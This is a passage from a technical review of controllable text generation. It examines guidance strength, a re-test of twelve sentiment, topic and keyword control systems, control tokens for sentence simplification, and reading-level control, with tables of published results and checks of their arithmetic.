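| awesome | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| all other words | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference that the code makes to this model in this context. A formal code hardly changes a text that is already formal, so guidance has little to amplify. An informal code changes it a lot, and guidance raises the probability of "awesome" from 25% under the informal code alone to 87%. GeDi amplifies the difference between the two codes regardless of what the large model would have written. It therefore makes a formal text even more formal, but overshoots less than classifier-free guidance when the requested style goes against the context.

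In practice, GeDi's guide is also a smaller model trained on different texts, so the two rules would rarely agree even in a balanced context.

Both rules can also favour words that hardly fit. In an equal mixture, a code can at most double a word's probability, but in a real model the increase can be much larger. Suppose a rare word has a probability of 0.0001 under the formal code and 0.00001 without it, a tenfold ratio compared with 1.5 for "excellent". If the other probabilities stay about the same as in the balanced example, classifier-free guidance gives the rare word a probability of less than 1% at a strength of 3 but about 32% at a strength of 5. Very small probabilities are also likely to be the least accurate, so strong guidance can turn a small error in the model into a strange word choice.

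The rule also accounts for only the next word, so it may favor a word that looks very formal but leads to a sentence the model can't finish well. At each step, it rescales the probabilities by a factor that depends on the words so far. The finished texts therefore don't appear in proportion to p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1), even though each step follows that formula. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), a paper on image generation, likewise notes that guidance generally doesn't produce whole outputs in this proportion.

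### How much guidance current models can take

Recent papers count strength in different ways. The figures below use the scale on which 1 means no amplification.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. They contrasted the desired system prompt (the instruction that applies to a whole conversation) with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". In the style test, the models had to write like someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, and a readability formula measured how many school grades the text was off target. The table shows averages across the five models.

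| Strength | Error in reading level | Formatting and length rules followed | Maths problems solved as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 grades | 70.0% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 2.2 grades | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 2.1 grades | 67.5% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain in style came by a strength of 2, and most of the damage came at higher strengths. These models had been told to do well at maths, so the last column shows a harm that a style score would miss. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 1.5 and 2, and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. Requests that conflict with a chatbot's training, such as pretending to be bad at maths, needed higher strengths.

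In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) measured success and perplexity over a wider range. Their main model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. The table shows their results for sentiment and length.

| Strength | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Right length | Perplexity |
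|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 84 | 33% | 255 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 31 | 88% | 121 |
| 2 | 65% | 36 | 79% | 125 |
| 3 | 64% | 53 | 81% | 257 |
| 4 | 62% | 70 | 69% | 675 |
| 5 | 58% | 132 | 57% | 1,364 |

A little guidance improved both sentiment control and perplexity. Raising the strength above 1.5 did not improve control any further and steadily worsened perplexity. At a strength of 5, the model produced the right sentiment slightly less often than with no amplification.

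Guidance also had most of its effect early. Zhou and colleagues switched it off partway through generation for prompts where they could find a safe point to do so, then let the model finish normally. Compared with constant guidance, this lowered perplexity from 55 to 35 for sentiment and from 228 to 122 for length, with little or no loss of control.

*Flow Map Language Models* (2026) reports that models applying the multiplicative rule to word probabilities produced nonsense or near-uniform text at strengths of 10 and above. The test used no style code and instead amplified the difference between a model and a weakened copy of itself, so these failures come from the rule rather than a particular attribute.

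A failure at high strength can also come from a badly designed rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, added a weighted log-probability from word-sequence counts to the scores of a small model, TinyLlama. With counts from *Don Quixote*, the output was usable only at the lowest weights, and it became less like the book as the weight rose. Asking the model for the style of Cervantes worked much better. As printed, the rule changed only the scores of words found in the count tables, and because a log-probability is never positive, it could only lower them. It therefore penalized words typical of the book. The result is weak evidence about guidance that compares two probabilities.

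Low perplexity doesn't prove that guided text reads well. Repetition is easy to predict, so it can lower perplexity while making the text worse. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied methods that adjust a model's internal values. When these methods succeeded in introducing a topic, fluency fell sharply, partly because the model repeated itself. The share of different words in a text tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did. Very high perplexities, like those in the table above, are still a clear warning.

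The benefit of guidance also depends on how well a model already follows its prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) used guidance with a threshold that excludes words to which the model assigns low probability. Guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's results on every test, but it added little or nothing after further training on pairs of better and worse answers to system prompts. The threshold brought modest gains.

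Few users have access to such a setting. Guidance needs the model's scores for every word, which usually means using an open model, and it roughly doubles the computation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that large language models do not commonly use guidance when generating text, and applies the same contrast during training instead.

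## Twelve control systems re-tested

Nearly all the success rates so far come from the people who built the systems, and each team chose its own prompts and classifiers. Lorandi and Belz instead ran twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts and scored every output with the same classifiers.

Lorandi and Belz found eight of the systems by searching conference papers in September 2023 for methods that control sentiment, topic or keywords and have public code and trained models. They added CTRL and PPLM, which other teams often used for comparison, and two chatbots that take requests in plain words.

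| System | How it applies control | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Trains a whole model with a code at the start of each text | Topic |
| C BART | Inserts and replaces words around the required keywords | Keywords |
| Multi CTG | Searches for a prefix that suits several attributes at once | Sentiment and topic together |
| Prior CTG | Does the same in a simpler space, where attributes are easier to combine | Sentiment, topic, both together |
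| CAT-PAW | Steers more or less strongly at each word, depending on whether the attribute fits there | Sentiment, topic |
| PPLM | Uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal values before each word | Sentiment, topic, both together |
| GeDi | Uses a small model to compare two opposite codes | Sentiment, topic |
| DExperts | Adds one helper model's word scores and subtracts another's | Sentiment |
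| DisCup | Learns a prefix for each sentiment with a classifier's help | Sentiment |
| BOLT | Learns new adjustments to the word scores for each text | Sentiment, keywords |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Takes a written request | Everything |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Takes a written request | Everything |

A prefix here is a set of learned vectors that takes the place of a readable code.

The prompts were 5,000 openings of web texts, 1,571 items from a story-completion test, 625 captions, and the 35 short openings from PPLM's original test, such as "The potato". The overall averages weight each set by its size, so the web texts account for 69% of each average and PPLM's prompts for 0.5%.

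### Sentiment scores from three classifiers

Three classifiers judged whether each text had the requested sentiment. A system that ignores the request scores 50%.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2 | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
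| Falcon | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| PPLM | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| BOLT | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| DExperts | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

GeDi ranks first according to two classifiers and fourth according to DeBERTa. DeBERTa missed 27% of positive human-written reviews but was almost always right when it called a review positive. It probably missed some of GeDi's positive texts too. When Lorandi and Belz used the three classifiers' majority verdict instead of their average, GeDi's score rose to 97.4% and it took first place.

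All three classifiers have to label a text positive or negative, even if it is neither. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), who introduced PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models*, also used human judges, who could choose neither. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 52.2% with a classifier and 19.3% with the judges. A single PPLM sample scored 64.4% with the classifier and 39.6% with the judges. Lorandi and Belz used no human judges, so the scores of 61% to 64% for CAT-PAW and BOLT may come from texts in which most readers would notice no particular sentiment.

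### Topic scores and the codes CTRL lacks

The four topics were world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They come from AG News, a collection of labelled news articles used to train all three topic classifiers. Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are different, given here as a percentage.

| System | Topics with a matching code | Right topic | SLOR | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
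|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | All four | 84.3% | 11.1 | 152 | 47.9% |
| GeDi | All four | 84.0% | 11.5 | 112 | 61.9% |
| PPLM | Science and technology | 72.1% | 13.1 | 28 | 36.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Science and technology | 62.0% | 13.0 | 20 | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 | All four | 55.6% | 13.4 | 25 | 31.5% |
| Falcon | All four | 45.9% | 12.8 | 1,678 | 33.3% |
| CTRL | All but world news | 40.6% | 15.0 | 18 | 4.2% |

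Few of CTRL's codes match these topics. It has no code for world news. Lorandi and Belz used "Fitness" for sports, and "Finance" and "Legal" for business. A text about gym exercises can follow the "Fitness" code perfectly, yet a classifier may not label it as sports news. With the "Legal" code, CTRL wrote about a lawsuit over a swimming pool, which is not business news either.

In a test by Dathathri and colleagues, which used other topics, human judges rated CTRL's text on topic 50.0% of the time and PPLM's 56.0%. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, which suggests that the mismatched codes lowered CTRL's score considerably.

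The baseline also differs between rows. A system that ignores its code writes the same mix of topics whatever the request, so it scores exactly 25% across all four topics because each text matches one request in four. CTRL's average seems to cover three topics, so a version that ignored its codes could reach 33% if none of its texts resembled world news. If the average counts CTRL's six codes separately, the limit rises to 50%, because three of them stand for science and technology. CTRL's score of 40.6% is weak evidence that the codes worked at all on these prompts.

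For PPLM and CAT-PAW, the baseline is how often the classifiers would assign unsteered text to science and technology. Lorandi and Belz did not measure this. It may be high, since every system scored best on that topic. PPLM scored higher with the DeBERTa classifier (81.9%) than with the BERT classifier (65.9%), but Llama 2 scored lower with DeBERTa (47.6%) than with BERT (59.9%). One explanation is that DeBERTa assigns too many texts to science and technology, which would raise the scores of systems tested only on that topic and lower those of the others. The scores of PPLM and CAT-PAW are not comparable with the 84% of GeDi and Prior CTG.

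### Why CTRL looks fluent and repetitive

CTRL had the highest fluency score in the topic test and by far the lowest diversity. Length explains only part of the low diversity. Distinct-2 falls as texts get longer, and CTRL's texts could run to 256 tokens, while PPLM's could run to 50. But even if PPLM's texts had been five times as long, with no new word pairs in the added text, PPLM would still have scored about 7%, above CTRL's 4.2%.

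Repetition could account for both results, because SLOR is higher when words are much more probable in context than without it. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 without context. In a fresh sentence, the scoring model might give it 0.05, which adds ln(0.05/0.001) ≈ 3.9 to the sum. In a phrase that has already occurred twice, the model might give it 0.9, which adds 6.8. A repetitive text therefore gets a high SLOR as well as a low perplexity.

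Lorandi and Belz list only one setting for CTRL, the maximum length. If the program otherwise used its defaults, it picked the most probable word each time, without the penalty on words already used that Keskar and colleagues recommend. That would make repetitive loops likely, but confirming this would require reading the generated texts.

### When SLOR and perplexity disagree

Falcon's SLOR in the topic test is close to PPLM's, although its perplexity of 1,678 suggests gibberish. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the two measures differ because of uncommon words, which SLOR corrects for.

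Falcon's perplexity is 60 times PPLM's, a difference of 4.1 in average log-probability, but their SLOR scores differ by only 0.3. The correction for word rarity could account for the rest only if Falcon's words were on average more than 40 times rarer than PPLM's, which is hard to believe of ordinary English.

A few extreme texts are a likelier cause. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of 200,000, the average is about 2,030. SLOR uses logarithms, so one such text hardly affects its average. *DExperts* reports this problem for PPLM, whose average perplexity rose above 140 because of occasional very bad outputs. If so, Falcon mostly wrote fluent text and sometimes produced something very strange, which neither average alone would show.

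The prompted models, Falcon and Llama 2, cause most of the disagreement between SLOR and perplexity. The two measures should correlate negatively, because high SLOR and low perplexity both count as good. For sentiment, the correlation was −0.07 across all systems and −0.98 without these two models. For topic, it was −0.38 with them and −0.86 without them.

### Including every keyword

In the keyword test, each request came with a set of words such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server".

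| System | At least one keyword | All keywords | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 9.7 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 | 89.8% | 27.6% | 13.2 |
| Falcon | 63.6% | 28.8% | 11.6 |

C BART included every keyword in every text because it builds each sentence around the keywords, while the other systems only make them more likely to appear. Both C BART and BOLT had lower SLOR scores than any system in the sentiment and topic tests, probably because forcing four unrelated words into a story made it less fluent.

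Lorandi and Belz combine several such measures into one average, which is 64.1% for BOLT. This average doesn't show the difference between nearly always including one word and seldom including them all. BOLT's keyword results come only from PPLM's 35 prompts, because BOLT needed almost five minutes per text.

### Getting sentiment and topic right together

For texts with two requested attributes, earlier papers usually averaged the two success rates, so a text requested as negative sports news scored half a point if it was positive sports news. Lorandi and Belz counted a text as correct only if both attributes were right, using the majority verdict for each.

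| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The last column is close to the product of the first two. For Prior CTG, 0.855 × 0.649 gives 55.5%, and for PPLM, 0.597 × 0.866 gives 51.7%. So a text with the right sentiment was about as likely as any other to have the right topic. But asking for both at once lowered Prior CTG's scores by majority verdict, from 82.7% to 64.9% for topic and from 92.4% to 85.5% for sentiment.

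Lorandi and Belz write that PPLM did best at getting both topic and sentiment right, although their table has Prior CTG slightly ahead. The two systems also had different tasks. PPLM presumably used only its science and technology codes here too. With a topic score of 86.6%, it would have got both right 43% of the time even if the requested sentiment had no effect on its output. Prior CTG had to produce four topics, so with its sentiment score it would have got both right only 21% of the time if the requested topic had no effect.

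### Two scores that equal chance

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) designed Multi CTG for this task, so it should have done well. They describe it in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. The system turns each training sentence into a point, so that sentences with similar attributes lie near each other. To write negative sports news, it starts from a candidate point, finds the nearest negative sentences and the nearest sports sentences, moves to their weighted average and repeats. It then turns the final point into a prefix. A simpler method would average the centres of all the negative sentences and all the sports sentences, but that average can land where few sentences have both attributes.

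In the original test, this gave the right sentiment 86.7% of the time and the right topic 84.8% of the time. Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran the published code for *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* and got 84.9% and 84.5%. If the two attributes were independent, both would have been right about 72% of the time in the rerun.

In the twelve-system test, the scores of 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5% were almost exactly one half, one quarter and one eighth. Any system that writes the same texts for all eight combinations gets these scores, because each text matches one sentiment in two, one topic in four and one combination in eight. It is more likely that the requested attributes never reached the model in that test than that harder prompts weakened control, because harder prompts would be unlikely to bring all three scores so close to chance.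 This is an inference from the scores, and the published settings don't show where the request could have been lost.

For DExperts, the settings do offer an explanation. Its rule for the word scores is

new scores = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z comes from the main model, z⁺ from a helper trained on positive text and z⁻ from one trained on negative text. The *DExperts* paper used α = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. The appendix by Lorandi and Belz lists α = 0.0, which removes the helpers and leaves plain GPT-2.

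DExperts scored 50.5% on the 5,000 web openings, which the original paper chose because plain GPT-2 continues them positively about half the time. The appendix could contain a misprint, but the setting and the score are consistent, so the result probably doesn't show how well DExperts works.

### The original claims

For eight scores, Lorandi and Belz found a counterpart in the original papers on a matching set of prompts.

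| System | Attribute | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell, and the correlation between the two columns is only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do. But without the DExperts pair, the correlation for the other seven pairs is 0.74.

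Several other pairs of scores are not directly comparable. PPLM's original 78.8% came from generating several texts per prompt and keeping the one its own classifier scored highest. With one text per prompt, as in the re-test, Dathathri and colleagues reported 64.4%, so PPLM's score rose by 18 points rather than 3.

The CAT-PAW pairs are even less alike. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked only for positive text, after the openings "My dog died" and "The food is awful". The 52.1% is the average score for a GeDi-based version of CAT-PAW over many control strengths, including very weak ones. Plain GPT-2 scored about 25% on the same test. The 49.1% listed for topic also appears in the paper as a sentiment score, and the paper measured topic control by counting keywords, so that pair may compare sentiment with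 topic.

The original scoring of Prior CTG's topics was more lenient. It seems to have used one classifier to check whether the text fitted the requested topic, while the re-test checked which of four topics fitted best. The drop in sentiment score is harder to explain. Lorandi and Belz got 99.3% on the same 35 prompts in their 2024 rerun, and the three classifiers in the re-test gave closely matching results for Prior CTG, so the settings for generating text may have changed. BOLT's 15-point drop is the largest without an obvious cause.

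### Specialised systems and prompted chatbots

Lorandi and Belz also conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general language models. But on sentiment, Llama 2 beat PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and the apparently unsteered DExperts, and scored within two points of the best system.

The chatbots were at a disadvantage in the topic test. GeDi and Prior CTG were trained on the four topics in AG News, the collection also used to train the classifiers. The prompts for Llama 2 and Falcon asked only for a text with a "World" topic, without explaining that this meant international news. World news and business were the weakest topics for every system except GeDi and Prior CTG. Asking for "international news" would have been a fairer test.

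The tables show Llama 2's and Falcon's scores on requests without examples. Adding two examples lowered Llama 2's sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1% and Falcon's from 79.8% to 65.8%. The examples may have caused the drop, because a chatbot that imitated the ones for the web openings would write neutral news. The "negative" example was a neutral sentence about a test article "a quarter the size of the sail the company plans to fly", and the "positive" one was about the cooling of the moon's interior.

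The specialised systems were much smaller. DisCup needed about 5 GB of memory and half a second per text, while Llama 2 needed 138 GB and about two seconds. But the smaller systems were not always faster. PPLM took 37 seconds per text for sentiment.

Llama 2 and Falcon both date from 2023, so these results don't rank current chatbots against specialised systems.

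## Simplification tokens and predicted control values

Most requests in that re-test named a sentiment or a topic, but in sentence simplification a control code is usually a number, such as the output's target length relative to the original. Somebody has to choose that number, and if they choose badly, a system can follow the code exactly and still write the wrong sentence.

Louis Martin and colleagues built ACCESS, the best-known system of this kind, and described it in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*. They trained a transformer on WikiLarge, a set of 296,402 automatically matched sentence pairs from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. Four tokens before each original sentence described how the simple version differed from it.

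### How the values are computed

- The length token is the number of characters in the simple sentence divided by the number in the original. "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" has 71 characters and its simple version, "He teaches in London", has 22, so the value is 0.3.
- The similarity token uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other. Identical sentences score 1, and the London pair scores 0.37.
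- The word-frequency token starts from a list of words ranked by how common they are, with 1 for the most common. A sentence's score is the third quartile of the logarithms of its words' ranks, a value that three quarters of its words don't exceed. The token is the simple sentence's score divided by the original's.
- The depth token treats the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. It compares the longest chains in the two trees. (The paper's definition divides the original's depth by the simple sentence's, but its general rule and its examples fit the opposite order.)

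All values go up or down in steps of 0.05. For each token, 1.00 asks for no change.

The successor system, MUSS, uses the same tokens but counts only replaced characters when measuring similarity. The earlier measure also fell when words were cut, so the similarity token partly duplicated the length token.

Because of the logarithms, a word-frequency value of 0.75 represents a larger change than it appears to. Suppose three quarters of the original's words are among the 5,000 most common in English. At a value of 0.75, the target is a sentence with three quarters of its words among the 5,000^0.75 ≈ 600 most common. At 0.50 the cutoff is 71 words, and at 0.25 it is 8. Hardly any real sentence meets the 8-word cutoff, so the training pairs can't have contained many good examples of it.

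### One sentence at four values

Martin and colleagues show how a sentence about nature trails changes when they vary only the word-frequency value. They kept the length token at 1.00 so that the model would not just shorten the sentence.

| Value | What the trails are | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (same as the original) | "designated as nature trails" | "people learning about the natural world" |
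| 0.75 | "called nature trails" | unchanged |
| 0.50 | "known as nature trails" | "people as well as by people who are in the world" |
| 0.25 | "also called nature trails" | unchanged |

The token worked as intended at 0.75. It damaged the second half of the sentence at 0.50, and at 0.25 the output was almost the same as at 0.75. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model has little to learn from at very low values.

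Another sentence introduced the debut album of the heavy metal band Iron Maiden. At 0.50, the output called Iron Maiden "a city of the state of Arkansas". The output is fluent and uses common words, so neither a word count nor a perplexity score would reveal the factual error.

Li and Shardlow (2024), in *How do control tokens affect natural language generation tasks like text simplification*, rebuilt ACCESS on BART, the model Chai and colleagues used for headlines, and saw the same return to the original wording. In their example, a character "impetuously defies" a law. At 0.8 he "deliberately defies" it, at 0.6 he "does not follow" it, and at 0.4 he "impetuously defies" it again. "Deliberately" is more common than "impetuously", but it means nearly the opposite.

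The other three tokens, including the one for similarity, were set to 1.00 in this test, so the model was asked for both easier words and an exact copy. When Li and Shardlow lowered the similarity value to 0.8, a word-frequency value of 0.4 did have an effect. "Initiates" became "starts", and a "premature migration" became having to "move away".

### What else moved

Martin and colleagues tested each token at values of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 on 2,000 sentences. They again fixed the length token at 1.00, except when testing that token.

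The length token worked best. Output lengths clustered around each requested value with little overlap. Shorter outputs also had shallower sentence structure and were less similar to the original, while word frequency hardly changed. The similarity token also clearly affected similarity, but at 0.25 it produced ungrammatical nonsense.

The tokens for word frequency and depth changed those properties less. The paper still concludes that both have the desired effect, but its evidence for these two is largely printed examples. In one example, a depth value of 0.75 made the model split the sentence about trails into two.

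Some changes made to match the tokens also removed or altered facts. With the length token at 0.25, the output was "Some trails are used by people", which is true but uninformative. With the similarity token at 0.25, a sentence about Debussy's *Nocturnes* became a claim that he wrote orchestral music "when he was 17 years old", though the original doesn't give his age.

Li and Shardlow show a similar problem with depth. Their original sentence names four gospels and says they were probably written between AD 65 and 100. At a depth value of 0.8, the model split the sentence as requested and dropped the Gospel of John, but still referred to "four canonical texts". At 0.6, it included John again but applied the dates only to that gospel.

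### One value for a whole test set

The usual score for simplification is SARI, which compares the output with the original text and with several human simplifications. It measures how closely the words and phrases the system added, kept and deleted match the human choices, and averages the three results on a scale from 0 to 100.

Martin and colleagues chose the control values that gave the highest SARI on a validation set and used them for every test sentence. On the validation set, a model without tokens scored 37.1. Adding the word-frequency token raised the score to 39.4, and adding the similarity token as well raised it to 41.1. Further tokens brought no significant gain. On the test set, the best version scored 41.9, compared with 40.5 for the best earlier system.

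A fixed control value helps, even though it contains no information about the particular sentence, because it selects the kind of training pair the model imitates. The training pairs vary widely in how much the simple version leaves out, while the human simplifications in the validation set keep nearly everything and are on average 93% as long as the originals. Part of the gain therefore comes from adapting to one test set, and someone writing for other readers would need other values.

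MUSS extends this approach to ordinary paraphrases. Its basic version learned from 1.2 million English pairs found on the web, in which neither sentence has to be simpler, so the tokens had to steer the model toward simpler output. On ASSET, a test set with ten human simplifications per sentence, this version scored 42.7. Copying the original scores 20.7, and a plain transformer trained on the same paraphrases scored 38.0. MUSS also started from BART, which accounts for some of its lead over the plain transformer. The human simplifications, scored against one another, reached 44.9.

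The fixed values don't need much tuning. MUSS took 50 original sentences and 50 unrelated simple ones, divided the average length of the simple sentences by that of the originals, and used the result, 0.8, for all four tokens. This scored 42.5 on ASSET, only 0.2 points below the tuned values. On TurkCorpus, whose human editors changed less, the same method scored 1.3 points below the tuned values.

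Volunteers also rated 50 sentences from each source from 0 to 4.

| Source of the sentences | Simpler | Fluent | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 1.40 | 3.46 | 3.10 |
| MUSS, paraphrases only | 1.88 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| MUSS, best version | 2.22 | 3.90 | 3.12 |
| Human editors | 1.80 | 3.78 | 3.44 |

Raters judged the best version of MUSS to write simpler sentences than the human editors but to keep the meaning less well. Only one person rated each sentence, and most of the margins of error are around 0.3, so neither difference is certain. The paper does report that MUSS sometimes invented or dropped names.

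### A value for each sentence

Li and Shardlow trained a separate model to predict each control value from the original sentence instead of using fixed values. They compared the results with the best fixed values and with oracle values averaged over the ten human simplifications in ASSET.

| Token | Average prediction error | R² | SARI, predicted | SARI, oracle | SARI, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
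| Length | 0.094 | 0.56 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 40.6 |
| Similarity | 0.071 | 0.47 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| Word frequency | 0.046 | −0.20 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 41.4 |
| Depth | 0.108 | 0.57 | 36.7 | 37.7 | 40.7 |
| All four | – | – | 42.8 | 44.6 | 44.6 |

The first four rows come from simplifiers with only one token. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every sentence the average value.

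The word-frequency predictor had the smallest error, but it was still less accurate than predicting a constant. The true values for this token hardly differ between sentences (their standard deviation works out at about 0.06), so any guess near the average has a small error. Average error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the true values vary.

More surprisingly, fixed values did as well as oracle values or better. In the single-token rows, Li and Shardlow chose the fixed values on the test sentences, which gives those values some advantage. But the bigger reason is probably that the fixed values are the ones that produce the highest SARI, while the oracle values only describe what the human editors did.

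Lowering the word-frequency token from 1.00 to 0.75 raised SARI by 9.6 points. Within SARI, the score for deletions rose by 32.7 points and the score for additions by 3.3, while the score for keeping the right words fell by 7.1. Replacing a word counts as both a deletion and an addition. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the output with the human versions, was 0.73 at the best fixed value and 0.86 with oracle values. The fixed value seems to have beaten the oracle values on SARI by changing the sentences more than the human editors did, which a reader might not want.

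Li and Shardlow also predicted one value at a time and kept the other three fixed. SARI was 44.6 with a predicted length, the same as with four fixed values, but fell to 42.8 with a predicted depth, although the two predictors were about equally accurate. Predictor accuracy was therefore not the main influence on SARI.

Their predictor takes only the sentence as input, which assumes that every sentence has one ideal simplification. But simplifying a sentence for eight-year-olds requires more changes than simplifying it for teenagers. Agrawal and Carpuat's predictor can account for this because it also takes the reader's school grade as input. They found that it gave better simplifications than searching for one set of control values for the whole corpus.

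The two studies need not conflict. ASSET has no separate target grades, so one set of control values can suit most of it, but one set cannot suit several grades at once. The design with grades is also easier to use, because a teacher knows what grade the pupils are in but not how deep the syntax tree of the next sentence should be.

*SimpCue* (2026) replaces the numbers with cues in the prompt that point to what is difficult in each sentence. The cues come from experts' annotations of complexity.

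### Obeying the wrong value

When a predictor chooses the value, the final error has two parts:

produced − ideal = (produced − requested) + (requested − ideal)

Suppose a reader needs a sentence 60% as long as the original, but the predictor chooses 0.9 and the simplifier writes one 90% as long. The entire error of 0.3 comes from the predictor, so control would look perfect if we compared outputs only with their tokens. Errors in the two parts can also cancel out. For example, the predictor might choose 0.8 and the simplifier might cut too much, producing a sentence that happens to be 60% as long as the original.

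An evaluator can separate the predictor's errors from the simplifier's by running the same simplifier on the same sentences with oracle values and with predicted ones. The gap between requested and produced values measures how closely the simplifier follows the tokens, and the gap between predicted and oracle values measures the predictor's error. The difference in quality between the two runs measures how much the predictor's errors affect the output. In Li and Shardlow's test with all four tokens, using predicted values lowered SARI by 1.8 points. This figure is only an estimate, because human editors differ and an oracle value is one of several acceptable choices.

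### Reading levels in current models

A token can also name the reading level itself, which a user can choose without a predictor. Hubarava and Gao (2026), in *Taming CATS*, trained open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on such tokens. The level came from a readability formula, usually Flesch–Kincaid, which estimates the American school grade a text suits:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

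Splitting a 20-word sentence into two of ten words lowers the grade by 3.9, even if every difficult word stays.

Hubarava and Gao took the target grades from human simplifications, so their figures measure only how closely the models' output matched those grades. Qwen3-8B missed the target by an average of 1.0 grade on public administration texts and by 2.2 to 2.4 grades on medical, encyclopedic and news texts. The smallest Llama missed by 2.5 to 4.3 grades. On the public administration and medical texts, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 14 billion. The models generally wrote text that was simpler than the original but not as simple as requested.

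These errors are not clearly smaller than those of plain prompting. When Dong and colleagues asked models to write like someone of a given age, the models were off by 2.7 grades, though on a different task.

The same study also trained length tokens and concludes that models learn these less well. In the sentence-level training data, the human simplification is usually about as long as the original, so models can learn little from the token. On the public administration texts, Qwen3-8B missed the requested length ratio by only 0.04, but a model that ignored the token and never shortened anything might do almost as well there.

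Hubarava and Gao used no human judges, who could have assessed problems like those in the paper's printed examples. In one original sentence, something can destroy an entire orchard "under optimal conditions". Two Llama models wrote that "the fungus" can destroy an entire orchard, but left out the condition. Another model copied the sentence unchanged.

Language teachers more often use the CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native readers. *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024) tested whether prompts alone could simplify sentences from levels B2 to C2 to B1, A2 or A1. Some prompts only named the level, while others added its official description, three example sentences or both. *Right at My Level* (2026) cites this work as evidence that large language models still don't reliably produce text at a specific level.

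The paper's own model is trained to raise vocabulary coverage, the share of a text's content words that suit the learner's level. It uses the CEFR and the standard proficiency scales for Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and it reached higher coverage than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5. Those two general models were presumably not trained on this score, so the comparison is a little uneven. A text with high coverage can still be hard because of its grammar.

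*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a manual check of grammar in which 45 of 60 simplified texts were at the requested level. Automatically measured similarity in meaning to the original fell steadily as the requested level became lower, and it fell most for scientific texts. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a simpler text uses different words and leaves things out, but the paper suggests that scientific texts are also harder to simplify without changing their meaning.

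## Control codes for keeping to the source

Simplification models that followed their codes for length or word choice sometimes dropped or invented facts. A code can also represent faithfulness itself. Each training text must then be labeled for how well its source supports it, and the user always requests the best value.

### Tagging how much a text invents

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses control codes to keep generated text faithful to its source. It tests them on WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. About 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the table, so a model trained on them learns to add information the table doesn't support.

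She scored each sentence in two ways. The overlap score is

1 − (different words in the sentence that also occur in the table) / (different words in the sentence)

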